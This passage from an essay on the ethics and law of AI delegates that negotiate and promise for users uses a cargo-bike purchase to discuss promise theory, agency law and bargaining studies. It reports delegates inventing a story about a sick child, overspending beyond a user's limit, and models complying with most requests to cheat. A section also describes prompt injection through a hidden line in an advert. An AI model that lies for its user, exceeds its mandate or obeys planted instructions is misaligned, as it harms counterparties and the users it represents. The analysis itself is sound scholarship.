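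On these views a promisor has to intend to bind herself. Lena can't have intended to bind herself to Saturday, but she may have intended to let the delegate settle terms that would bind her. Whether that is enough depends on whether she can pass on her power to promise. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) argues that authorisation transfers a normative power, such as the power to promise, to a proxy, and so does more than permit the proxy to act. Lena can pass on only the powers she has, so her delegate cannot promise the seller the use of a neighbour's van.

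Raz's reason for the power to promise supports this up to a point. Lena has more control over her life if her delegate can strike a bargain while she is at work, but she would have less if software could bind her to anything. Owens's reason also seems to apply, because the seller wants a say over what happens on Saturday, whoever typed the message. Shiffrin's account raises more doubt, since it bases the power on our need to form close relationships on equal terms. If Lena's delegate promised a grieving friend that she would visit every week, the friend could reasonably feel that Lena had not promised anything, and would have more reason to mind than a stranger selling a bike.

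On this view, a general authorisation can be enough, provided Lena knew she was giving one. If she believed the delegate could only search and pay, she never intended it to make promises for her, so she has not exercised her power to promise, even indirectly.

### What the seller was led to expect

T. M. Scanlon explains promises without any special power. We have a duty not to manipulate people unfairly, and someone who gives an assurance and then ignores it has violated that duty. Scanlon's Principle F lists the conditions, which in Lena's case would be these:

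- Lena voluntarily and intentionally leads the seller to expect her by Saturday.
- She knows that the seller wants to be assured of this.
- She acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to believe she has given it.
- The seller knows that she has these intentions and beliefs.
- She intends the seller to know this, and knows that the seller does.
- The seller knows that she has this knowledge and intention.

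If all of them hold, Lena must come unless the seller lets her off or she has some special justification.

Lena gave no thought to Saturday, so she meets none of the conditions about her own mind. She might still meet them under a more general description, if she intended sellers to expect that she would do whatever her delegate agreed to, within reason. But the seller must also know that she intended this. A seller who has been dealing openly with a delegate can know it, but one who thinks Lena is typing has only the false belief that she personally decided to come on Saturday, which can't count as knowledge. Under Principle F, then, a general authorisation suffices only if the seller knows about the delegate. This is odd, because a seller who doesn't know relies on the message just as much.

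Expectation theories also have trouble with people whom nobody believes. Scanlon discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that his friend no longer expects him to keep the next one. If the duty comes from the expectation, it is hard to see why he has to keep it. For delegates, this would mean that the less reliable the software, the less its users owed. The theories may also be circular. An old friend could expect Lena to come because of her record, but the seller has never met her. The seller's best reason to expect her is that she is obliged to come, and on this theory she is obliged to come only because the seller expects her.

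Scanlon's starting point does help with Friday evening. Once Lena has read the message, she knows that the seller is waiting for her, and she can easily correct the mistake. If she says nothing, she deliberately lets the seller go on believing something false. She therefore has a duty to write to the seller at once, though perhaps not to turn up.

### Promising as a shared practice

David Hume thought promises would make no sense without a human convention. John Rawls compared such actions to moves in baseball, where nobody could hit a home run without the rules. Rawls's central rule of promising is that someone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances must do X unless an excuse applies. The promise must be voluntary and deliberate. Hume explained the duty to keep a promise by the moral feelings people develop once they see how useful the practice is. Rawls based the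 duty on fairness, because he thought people who voluntarily take the benefits of a just practice should follow its rules.

This approach sets the fewest conditions on Lena's state of mind. She must have sent the delegate voluntarily and deliberately, but the practice of promising can determine whether its words count as hers. People have long made promises through agents and clerks, so a general authorisation could well be enough. Lena has also benefited from people treating such messages as promises, since that is why the seller kept the bike for her. If she now calls the message mere software output, she is free-riding on everyone who keeps their word.

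People have not yet settled on a rule for when an AI delegate's promise binds its user. Any rule would have to be fair, and it would be unfair to bind people to every sentence a program wrote under their names.

Scanlon objects that such theories misidentify who is wronged. If Lena's wrong is to abuse the practice of promising, she wrongs everyone who relies on it, but the seller, who still has the cargo bike and is moving on Sunday, seems to be the one with a complaint. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace therefore combine the two approaches. In their view, the practice explains why there is an obligation, and the seller's betrayed trust explains why breaking it wrongs the seller in particular.

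Their combination seems to suit delegates best, because it lets Lena owe something she never thought of and makes clear to whom she owes it. It also does not rely on a power to promise that exists apart from any convention. Murphy (2025) argues against such natural normative powers in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*. Liberman (2020) thinks that each of the three families of theory gets something right about ordinary promises.

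### Ambassadors and shipowners

Grotius also considered promises that ambassadors, ships' captains and merchants' agents make for other people. He held that we must honour such promises if the people making them clearly had "special, or general instructions" from us to do so. On this view general instructions are enough, so Lena need not have considered Saturday specifically to be bound.

He also holds that an agent who breaks secret orders can still bind the person who sent him. A king might give an ambassador public credentials to negotiate a treaty and privately forbid a particular concession. If the ambassador makes that concession anyway, it binds the king, because the other side could see only the credentials. Suppose Lena had told her delegate not to commit her to any day that week, and it promised Saturday anyway. If the seller had no way of knowing about her instruction, Grotius's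 rule would still bind her. She could complain to the company that makes the delegate, but that would not change her obligation to the seller.

There are limits to this. In a later chapter, *On the Faith on Those Invested With Subordinate Powers in War*, Grotius approves the Roman rule that an employer answers only for dealings closely connected with the agent's business. He also thinks Roman law was too harsh in making shipowners answer for everything their captains agreed to, because fear of unlimited claims would stop people from employing ships. In Holland, nobody could sue the owner for more than the value of the ship and its cargo. A similar rule for delegates might limit what Lena owes over a missed Saturday to roughly the price of the bike.

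Grotius also distinguishes an agent who delivers a promise from one appointed to make it. If Lena sends a messenger with her promise and changes her mind before he arrives, she can withdraw it even if he hasn't heard. If she has left the promising to an agent, a withdrawal he doesn't know about has no effect, because the promise depended on the agent's will. The delegate fits neither description well. It wasn't carrying Lena's decision about Saturday, because she hadn't made one. But it is also hard to say that the promise depended on the delegate's will, and Grotius requires anyone who makes a promise to have the use of reason.

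### Actual and apparent authority

Modern law preserves much of this in the distinction between actual and apparent authority. An agent has actual authority when the principal has given it, in words or by conduct that implies it. Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority* explains that this authority normally covers whatever is reasonably necessary for the principal's purpose. For example, an agent who may buy a bike can probably also agree on a day to collect it.

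An agent has apparent authority when the principal's behaviour leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. This is the modern counterpart of the ambassador's credentials, and it would apply if Lena had secretly ruled out Saturday. The appearance has to come from her, so the delegate cannot create it by claiming that it may make promises. But if she connected the delegate to her own marketplace account, she has given the seller good reason to think that messages from that account commit her.

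In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues object to treating AI systems as agents in this legal sense. Ordinary agency law assumes that one person instructs another, but the company that trains a model, the company that hosts it and the developer who builds a product on it all influence what a delegate does. The delegate also cannot reliably meet an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience.

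These are good reasons for Lena to be wary of her delegate, but they don't explain why the seller should have a weaker claim, because an agent owes those duties to the principal. An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, points out that a major goal of agency law is to protect outsiders, which is why principals have to accept authorised decisions they disagree with. In any case, American law can reach the same result by treating the delegate as Lena's instrument.

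### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

The best-known case about a chatbot's assurance is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy, stated on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel.

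Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

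The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means that the airline carelessly gave a customer false information and the customer reasonably relied on it. It did not decide that a chatbot's promise binds whoever deploys it. This matters for Lena because a person has to keep her promise however careful she was, while a negligence claim fails if she took reasonable care. If Lena tested the delegate thoroughly and had no reason to expect it to invent a collection date, she might owe the seller nothing under the reasoning in *Moffatt*.

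Even a successful claim would not oblige her to turn up. Damages for misrepresentation aim to put people where they would have been without the false statement, so the seller might recover the money lost by turning away the other buyer. Grotius similarly says that someone who expresses herself carelessly must repair the damage, though this duty comes from the injury and not from any promise.

### Whether an AI can promise at all

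Lena might object that the delegate never made a promise, because promising means committing oneself and a delegate has no self to commit. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot understand causes, so cannot understand other minds, and so cannot perform speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as promising or giving an order. Other philosophers stress that anyone who makes a promise must be open to sanctions for breaking it. A delegate that breaks its word may lose credibility, but that isn't bad for the delegate.

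The seller expects Lena to collect the bike. This objection would be decisive if the seller expected the delegate to do it, but as things are, the delegate only has to convey a commitment of Lena's or complete one. A letter conveys a commitment without promising anything. Something without a mind can also complete one. Suppose Lena writes to the seller, "I'll come on whichever day my calendar app shows as free," and the app shows Saturday. She has promised to come on Saturday, although she never thought of that day and the app cannot promise anything.

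In the calendar example, however, Lena knows exactly what she has left open. With a delegate she may not. Suppose the delegate also promises that she will feed the seller's cat during the move. She clearly has not agreed to that. The reply therefore works only for the kinds of detail that she knowingly left to the delegate or that obviously belong to the task, such as the collection date, even if she never considered the detail itself.

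Garcia-Godinez draws a related distinction. A company may authorise a spokesperson to announce a policy without choosing the words. If the spokesperson uses derogatory language, the company is the author of the announcement but not of that wording. Similarly, Lena may be the author of an agreement to collect the bike but not of an oath on her children's lives to be there by nine. But this can't excuse her from every detail. If she had agreed only to collect the bike at some point, the seller would have almost nothing to rely on.

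Garcia-Godinez would count a delegate as a proxy only if it were an autonomous agent that had accepted the role. The calendar example suggests that a promise can bind the user without this, because Lena still has to come on Saturday even though the app accepts no role.

### Promises that nobody seems to owe

Guido Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that treating AI systems as proxies ignores the person to whom a promise is owed. That person can demand that the promisor keep the promise in a way that outsiders cannot, whereas even strangers may blame a careless driver who injures someone. Löhr imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, that learns from its owner's habits. It promises its owner that it will buy a new product as soon as the product is released, but doesn't. Amazon can check whether the program works, but neither Amazon nor anyone else made the promise,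 so the owner has no one to hold to it. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap, and concludes that we must either extend our notion of responsibility to chatbots or accept that they do not really speak.

The owner in this example is also the person who receives the promise, so the assistant could only be promising on behalf of its maker. Lena's delegate, by contrast, is speaking to a stranger in her name about something she can do. Löhr grants that the proxy model works when someone orders chocolate through Alexa, because the buyer is then dealing with Amazon. The Saturday promise is much closer to that case.

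There could still be a responsibility gap if the delegate promised something about itself. Suppose it tells the seller, "I'll keep an eye on my messages in case your plans change," and then fails to. Lena cannot watch the delegate's messages for it, and she may not have known that it offered. Perhaps she owes the seller a delegate that works as advertised. But if the seller feels let down by whoever made the offer, there may be nobody who is an appropriate target of that feeling.

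Attributing everything the delegate says to the user would be the wrong way to close such gaps. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) warn against holding people responsible for claims they have not asserted. Assertions are harder to make on someone's behalf than promises are. Lena can keep a promise she never considered by turning up on Saturday, but if the delegate falsely says that her child is ill, she has no acceptable way to make that true.

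### Whether the seller has to know

Garcia-Godinez, following the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, says that outsiders must be able to recognise who is the principal and who is the proxy. If that were a strict condition for binding the principal, Lena could escape promises her delegate made by hiding that it acts for her. The requirement serves its purpose better if only the seller can invoke it.

Stephen Darwall's account of promises suggests why. He compares a promise to a gift, which has no effect if the other person refuses it, and says that people must be free to refuse without being deceived. The seller accepted a promise that seemed to come from Lena herself. If they would never have held the bike knowing that a program had made the promise, they have a reason to withdraw and sell to somebody else. Lena doesn't have that reason, because she was not deceived about who was writing.

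So the promise can bind Lena even if the seller doesn't know about the AI, at least if promising is a shared practice or a power that she can pass on. Under Scanlon's stricter conditions, she has only the weaker duties to correct the mistake and repair the damage if the AI wasn't disclosed. Disclosure is useful on any of these views because it lets the seller ask whether Lena has seen the date.

Telling the seller that they are dealing with an AI doesn't release Lena. Moffatt apparently knew that the chatbot was not an employee, and the tribunal still found that he could reasonably rely on it. A clear limit on the delegate's authority can release her. Grotius says an employer is not bound if he has given notice that nobody should contract with a particular agent, but the notice must have reached the other party. A delegate could therefore begin by writing, "I can agree a price, but Lena has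 to confirm the day." A general warning that AI makes mistakes would be much less useful, because if it cancelled every promise the delegate made, sellers would have no reason to negotiate with the delegate.

Lena could also have the delegate offer something weaker than a promise. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, describes "commitments" that are owed to another person but that either side can end, whereas only the person who receives a promise can release the promisor. Someone who has made a commitment can release herself by saying so, provided the other person accepted this arrangement when it was made. The delegate might write, "Lena will come on Saturday unless she tells you otherwise by Friday night." The seller could then decide whether to turn the other buyer away.

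## Concessions the user did not want

A delegate that can commit Lena to a Saturday can also agree to a bad price on her behalf. Whether she has to pay that price depends on what went wrong in the negotiation.

### Paying €2,900 when €2,400 would have done

Suppose the seller asks for €2,900 but would have settled for €2,400, and the delegate accepts the asking price straight away. Lena learns this from the seller. She still has to pay €2,900, because the price is within her mandate and she left the haggling to the delegate. The seller had no more duty to reveal their lowest price than Lena had to reveal her limit. Even if she writes a minute later, before the seller has turned anyone away, she can only ask for a lower price, and the seller may refuse.

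She may have a better complaint against the company that makes the delegate, because AI agents seem prone to making concessions their users don't want. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with each other over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget, and was told to get the lowest price it could. When the budget was at or above the retail price, buyers' agents tended to accept any offer within budget. The average discount shrank as budgets grew, and differed by nearly nine percentage points between the budget levels with the largest and smallest discounts. Some agents also revealed a large budget when the seller's agent asked, and then paid more than the retail price.

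Lena's €3,000 limit, which protects her from a much worse deal, may also have raised the price she paid. She might do better to give the delegate a lower limit and have it check with her if it can't find a bike within that limit.

Other experiments suggest why agents give money away. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents based on GPT-4o could do as well as people overall, but tended to make concessions to get their offers accepted, whereas people tended to stick to what seemed fair. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use it to their advantage, and that the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. If Lena's delegate works like this, the seller's first price may have mattered more than how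 much Lena valued the bike.

### Agreeing to €3,400 with a limit of €3,000

The delegate now agrees to pay €3,400, although Lena privately told it to stop at €3,000. How often this happens depends a lot on the model. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a small Qwen model went over budget in nearly 12% of cases, OpenAI's o3 in just under 3%, and GPT-4o-mini in less than 0.4%. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price. One of these budgets was even below the seller's cost, so the agent should have given up.

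Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer models in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, in which only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. Liang and Xu conclude that weaker models need an automatic check on every deal. A payment system that blocked payments over €3,000 would provide such a check for Lena.

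Without such a check, she probably has to pay the €3,400. Like the king whose ambassador broke secret orders, she is bound if she gave the seller good reason to think the delegate could settle the price, even if the delegate exceeded its mandate.

Lena can still explain the mistake and ask to renegotiate. If she writes within ten minutes and nobody else wanted the bike, a decent seller would probably let her cancel, but it is the seller's choice. If she does not have the money, she should at least make up the seller's loss. For example, if the seller turned down an offer of €3,200 and can now get only €3,000, she owes €200.

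If the marketplace shows the seller her limit, as a signed mandate would, Lena may walk away without paying anything.

### Ratification

The agreement does not bind Lena, but she may want the bike anyway. If so, she can ratify the deal, which means adopting an act that someone did in her name without authority. The law then treats the deal as if she had authorised it from the start. She can ratify it without endorsing the choice in her own mind. For example, she might do so grudgingly because she needs a bike by Monday.

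Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law, she must accept the whole deal or none of it, so she can't keep the bike and pay only €3,000. To ratify the deal, she must also know the important facts and act before the seller pulls out.

People can ratify a purchase through their actions as well as their words. If Lena knows the price and rides the bike to nursery every morning for a month, she has ratified the purchase, even if she complains about it to her friends. But if she thinks the bike cost €2,900 when it cost €3,400, riding it does not ratify the higher price. Putting it in her shed overnight to keep it dry while she arranges to return it does not ratify the purchase either.

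Some benefits are impossible to return. Suppose the delegate also hired a mechanic without Lena's permission, and the mechanic repaired the brakes before she heard about it. She cannot give the repair back, so keeping it does not show that she accepts the deal. She may still owe the mechanic something for the work.

Silence is harder to judge. It usually commits nobody, since otherwise strangers could bind us just by sending messages. But suppose the seller writes, "I'll take the advert down, then," and Lena reads this, knows about the €3,400 and doesn't reply. The seller can reasonably assume she agrees, and she could have objected in one sentence. If she never opened the message, she hasn't decided anything, though she may have been careless.

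A busy delegate could send its user dozens of notices a day. Target's rule that customers must promptly report unauthorised purchases comes close to treating silence as acceptance. That is reasonable if the customer has read the notice, but much less so if it was buried among forty others.

### A slip the seller notices

Suppose the seller asks for €2,100, and the delegate replies, "I accept your price of €2,700." The seller notices the error and writes back, "Great!" Lena's mandate allowed a price of €2,700, so she can't say that the delegate exceeded it. But she doesn't owe €2,700, because the seller knew the figure was a mistake and could not reasonably count on getting it. She should offer €2,100, and may call off the purchase if the seller insists on more.

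The seller's knowledge decides this case, but the law does not help everyone whose mistake the other side notices. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal discusses a nineteenth-century English case in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats from a farmer, thinking they were old. The trainer had to take the oats even if the farmer knew of this mistake. He could escape the contract only if the farmer knew that he believed the farmer was promising him old oats. The mistake had to be about the terms of the deal, not just the trainer's reasons for making it.

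Under this rule, Lena would be worse off if the delegate bought a flat-bed bike because it wrongly assumed that child seats would fit. She might still have to pay even if the seller noticed the mistake and kept quiet. Morally, though, that seller seems little better than one who pockets an extra €600 because of a typing error.

### When nobody is watching the trade

The seller could notice the slip only because a person was reading the messages. In *Quoine*, programs made the trades on both sides.

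In April 2017, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the buy and sell orders on the exchange. The remaining orders slowly ran out. The exchange's software then flagged two traders as possibly unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose software had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for more than 3,000 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

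The majority of the court held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. The two traders had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but this was a mistake about the circumstances, like the trainer's mistake about the oats. Both programs had done what their designers intended.

The court added that, even if the mistake had been about a term, B2C2 would have had to know about it. B2C2's software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and the court therefore looked at what its programmer knew from when he wrote the code until the trades. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit this. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the software running when it had no other prices to work from, thought a trade at the fallback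 price was unlikely, and had no sinister motive.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He thought the court should ask what a person would have believed if they had known the circumstances of the trade. If they would have seen at once that there had been a fundamental error, the court should be able to undo the trade, provided nobody else had come to depend on it. B2C2 realised the next morning that something had gone wrong, and sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown".

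Mance's approach works better for Lena if the seller also uses a delegate. A language model can give different replies to the same message, and the engineers who trained it never set a price for her bike, so it helps little to ask what they knew. But anyone who read the messages would see that €2,700 was a slip. The case for keeping a mistaken trade is also weaker in a private sale. Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible, but Lena and the seller had no such agreement.

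The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law has written a model law on automated contracting that countries can adopt. The law treats an automated system's actions as those of the person using it, even if the result was unexpected. An optional article protects that person if they could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew or should have known that they did not expect it. The article would protect Lena from the €2,700 slip, but not from the €3,400 agreement if her limit was hidden.

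The protection could shrink as people learn how often delegates make mistakes. A seller might say that Lena should have expected something like this. But the official remarks tie the test to the particular action, so knowing that her delegate might make some mistake should not be enough.

### A seller's agent that manipulates the delegate

Suppose the delegate pays €2,900 because the seller's agent has hidden a line in the advert telling any AI system that reads it to accept the asking price. This is called prompt injection, and Anthropic mentions it as a risk in markets where agents trade with each other. Lena may cancel the purchase and get her money back, or offer to keep the bike at a fair price. She had to accept the same price when her delegate haggled badly, but here the seller's agent interfered with her instructions to the delegate.

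Ordinary pressure does not have this effect. Human salespeople often ask customers about their budgets, and a delegate can decline to answer. If the seller's agent asks and then raises its price to match the reply, Lena has to accept the result. But if it invents a rival buyer, she can object to that lie about the sale just as she could to a lie about the frame.

The seller may know nothing about any of this, and would then be in the same position as Lena after her delegate invented the sick child. They are not to blame, but they should return the money, since they have it only because their software cheated someone. Having relied on the sale would not entitle them to keep the money, because their own agent's trick produced the sale. Fairness still requires them to return it even if Lena was somewhat careless in choosing a delegate that a hidden line of text could fool.

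### When one side has the better agent

A seller can also gain without any trick, by having a stronger model. Anthropic secretly tested this in Project Deal. In two of the four parallel markets, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Using data from all four markets, Anthropic estimated that Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average and bought it for $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. A broken bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller but $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller.

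The employees did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with weak agents paid up to about 2% more when they faced a strong seller's agent, and sellers with weak agents earned 9.5% less on average against a strong buyer's agent. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) likewise found that stronger models consistently got better deals against weaker ones.

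But Lena cannot protect herself just by choosing the most capable model. Liang and Xu found that a model's developer was a more reliable predictor of who gained than its capability was. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 70% of the gains with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. Alibaba's best model was also the weakest seller against the other companies' best models, keeping 27% of the gains.

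Instructions may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Liang and Xu traced part of the variation in how agents split the gains to their design, and how patient the agents were told to be explained 90% of that part. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic controlled for sellers' asking prices.

Lena's duty to keep a bargain with a private seller seems as strong as ever if neither of them knew that her agent was the weaker one. Although one could argue that she never accepted this disadvantage, people often don't know how well they haggle, and we don't usually release them from their bargains when they turn out to be bad at it. It is also hard to say what she lost, because neither the $38 that Haiku got for the broken bike nor the $65 was the fair price.

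It does matter that Lena can't see the disadvantage, because someone who knows they haggle badly can bring a friend or shop where prices are fixed. The company that makes her delegate can measure how well it bargains and should tell her the results. If the company sold her a poor negotiator as a good one, her complaint is against the company.

Unlike a private seller, a large merchant can test its agent against popular delegates and find out which ones give in. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that a firm with thousands of agents negotiating for it gains power as well as productivity. If a merchant raises its price whenever it detects a weak delegate, it is exploiting a known weakness, much like the seller who noticed the slip, although here the delegate has not misstated the price. A difference of a few euros would not justify breaking the agreement. But if the merchant charged Lena €2,900 for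 a bike that it sells to everyone else for €2,400, she could fairly ask for the difference back, and the merchant could not say that it had relied innocently on her agreement.

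## Felt agency, and how users and observers assign blame

Lena may owe the seller an apology for the story about the sick child without feeling that she did anything. The delegate told the story while she was at work, and she read it only later. She lacks what psychologists call a sense of agency, the feeling of having brought about an act and its effects. People without this feeling may take less care. "It didn't feel like me" also sounds like a reason not to blame her, though the seller and the neighbours may see it differently.

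### Ratings and time estimates

Someone who presses a light switch usually knows without thinking that they turned on the light. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, distinguish this immediate feeling of agency from a judgement of agency, which people make afterwards by working out who caused what. Researchers can measure the judgement by asking people to rate how far they caused an outcome. The feeling is harder to measure because asking people about it can lead them to start judging.

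Studies usually measure felt agency through an effect called intentional binding. When people deliberately press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, the two events seem closer together in time than they were. The effect disappears or reverses if the movement is involuntary, for example when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the finger twitch. Researchers therefore ask people to estimate the interval in milliseconds, and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of stronger felt agency.

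It is unclear whether shorter estimates show this. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites research suggesting that binding depends on seeing one event as the cause of another, whether or not anybody acted intentionally. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no significant correlation between people's time estimates and their answers to a questionnaire about agency. According to *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies*, researchers still disagree about how the two are related.

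Binding also works only over short intervals. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) note in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* that differences in felt agency no longer show up in people's estimates if the effect comes more than about four seconds after the action. Lena's delegate may act hours after she instructs it, so binding could not measure her sense of agency. The experiments below involve much quicker kinds of delegation.

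### People who give orders

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, had women in groups of three take turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could press a key that gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent €0.05, or another key that did neither. In some rounds the agent chose freely while the commander watched. In others the commander decided, the agent obeyed, and both earned the money.

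Agents who chose freely estimated the interval between the key press and a tone at 437 milliseconds on average, while agents under orders estimated it at 487, which suggests that obeying weakened their sense of agency. That feeling did not pass to the commanders, whose estimates averaged 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched.

Yet the same women rated their responsibility at 81.5% as commanders, not significantly lower than the 89% they reported as free agents. They knew that the shocks were their doing, even though their time estimates looked like a bystander's. They also ordered slightly more shocks than they gave themselves, about 32 out of 60 compared with 29.

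Using a machine as the agent does not seem to restore the sense of agency. In the later study by Caspar and colleagues, participants ordered either a person or a simple robot to deliver shocks. The researchers thought a robot might strengthen the sense of agency, because there would be no other person to share the responsibility with, but it made no difference. Nor did it matter whether participants decided on the shocks or just passed on the experimenter's orders. In both roles, brain regions linked to empathy responded less to the victim's pain than they had in people who delivered shocks themselves.

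Didion and colleagues used a harmless computer game. A participant pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a character moved that way and won or lost points. In one version, the participant chose the direction and the voice repeated it. In the other, the computer chose it at random. Judging by the time estimates, participants in both versions felt agency over the voice but not over the character's movement. The difference between voice and movement is more reliable than the finding that participants felt no agency over the movement, because the researchers adjusted the estimates in a way that tends to centre them on zero.

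In the ratings, by contrast, participants mostly judged that they had caused the movement if they had chosen the direction, and that they had not if the computer chose it. Lena's instruction to find a cargo bike for up to €3,000 falls between the two versions, since she chose the goal but not the messages. She might judge that she bought a bike but did not tell a lie, and she would be about right.

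The number of options also affects how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos from a delivery drone and decided what it should do in ten emergencies. An AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or only one. Those with one option made better decisions but felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else did, and they did not hold the AI's developer any more responsible. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

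This could matter for products that ask the user to approve each purchase. If the screen shows one bike and one button, Lena may approve the bike without feeling that she chose it. The comparison isn't perfect, because Lena can decline a bike and keep looking, whereas the participants could reject every action but rejecting them never got the drone out of trouble. Even so, showing her a second bike might make her feel more responsible than asking her to confirm the first one twice.

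### Cheating through a machine

People may feel less agency when they delegate and still behave just as well. The best evidence that they sometimes behave worse is *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which reports 13 experiments. In the first two main studies, participants saw ten die rolls and had to report the results. They earned one US cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

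| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Specified which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program learning from examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports, from honest to fully dishonest | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

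In one study, participants in the delegation group had to delegate, while in the other, participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The two studies had nearly the same results.

The 15% figure needs some care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who moved it a single notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers that people or programs reported. Participants probably also understood what they were asking for, because when a separate group predicted what the program would do with each set of examples, the most common prediction was correct.

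Köbis and colleagues think this happens because people don't like to see themselves as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the false reporting to the machine, whereas writing a rule to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1 makes the lie hard to miss. This doesn't fully explain the results, because honesty also fell when participants had to write explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

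Most delegates take instructions in ordinary language. When 390 participants wrote such instructions for the die task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, similar to the rate with explicit rules. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from an AI model than from a human agent, but the models were much more likely to comply. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Many of the human agents reported honestly instead, even though it cost them money.

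The researchers then tried a more realistic task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. This time participants asked for slightly more cheating from machines, telling them to declare 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for human agents. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, and the models carried out roughly 60% to 95%.

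A general reminder about honesty had little effect on most models in the die task. The most effective safeguard was a line at the end of the user's own message forbidding the model to misreport the rolls under any circumstances. These models are old, and current ones may refuse more often. Still, Lena would probably do better to write "don't invent anything about me or my family" than "be honest".

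Delegation can also make people less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found this in a game in which everyone risks a loss unless the group contributes enough. Whether delegating makes people behave worse may depend on what they can gain by it. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants who could pick an agent by its record on the die task preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Choosing a delegate because its maker advertises it as ruthless is worryingly similar.

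Telling the delegate "Get me the lowest price you can" is much like turning the dial towards profit. If Lena words it that way to avoid having to ask for a lie, she is at fault when she writes it, and not knowing what the delegate later says does not excuse her. If it never occurs to her that the delegate might lie, she has at most been careless, though the seller sees the same messages either way.

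### Too distant or too close

One explanation for why people behave badly through machines is that delegating makes them feel distant from the act. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term *moral disengagement* for the ways people set aside their own moral standards while doing harm, such as shifting responsibility to an authority, spreading it over a group, or thinking of the victims as less than human. A delegate makes some of this easier, since its user can tell herself that the software did it. On this hypothesis, she feels less like the author of what the delegate does, so its behaviour troubles her less.

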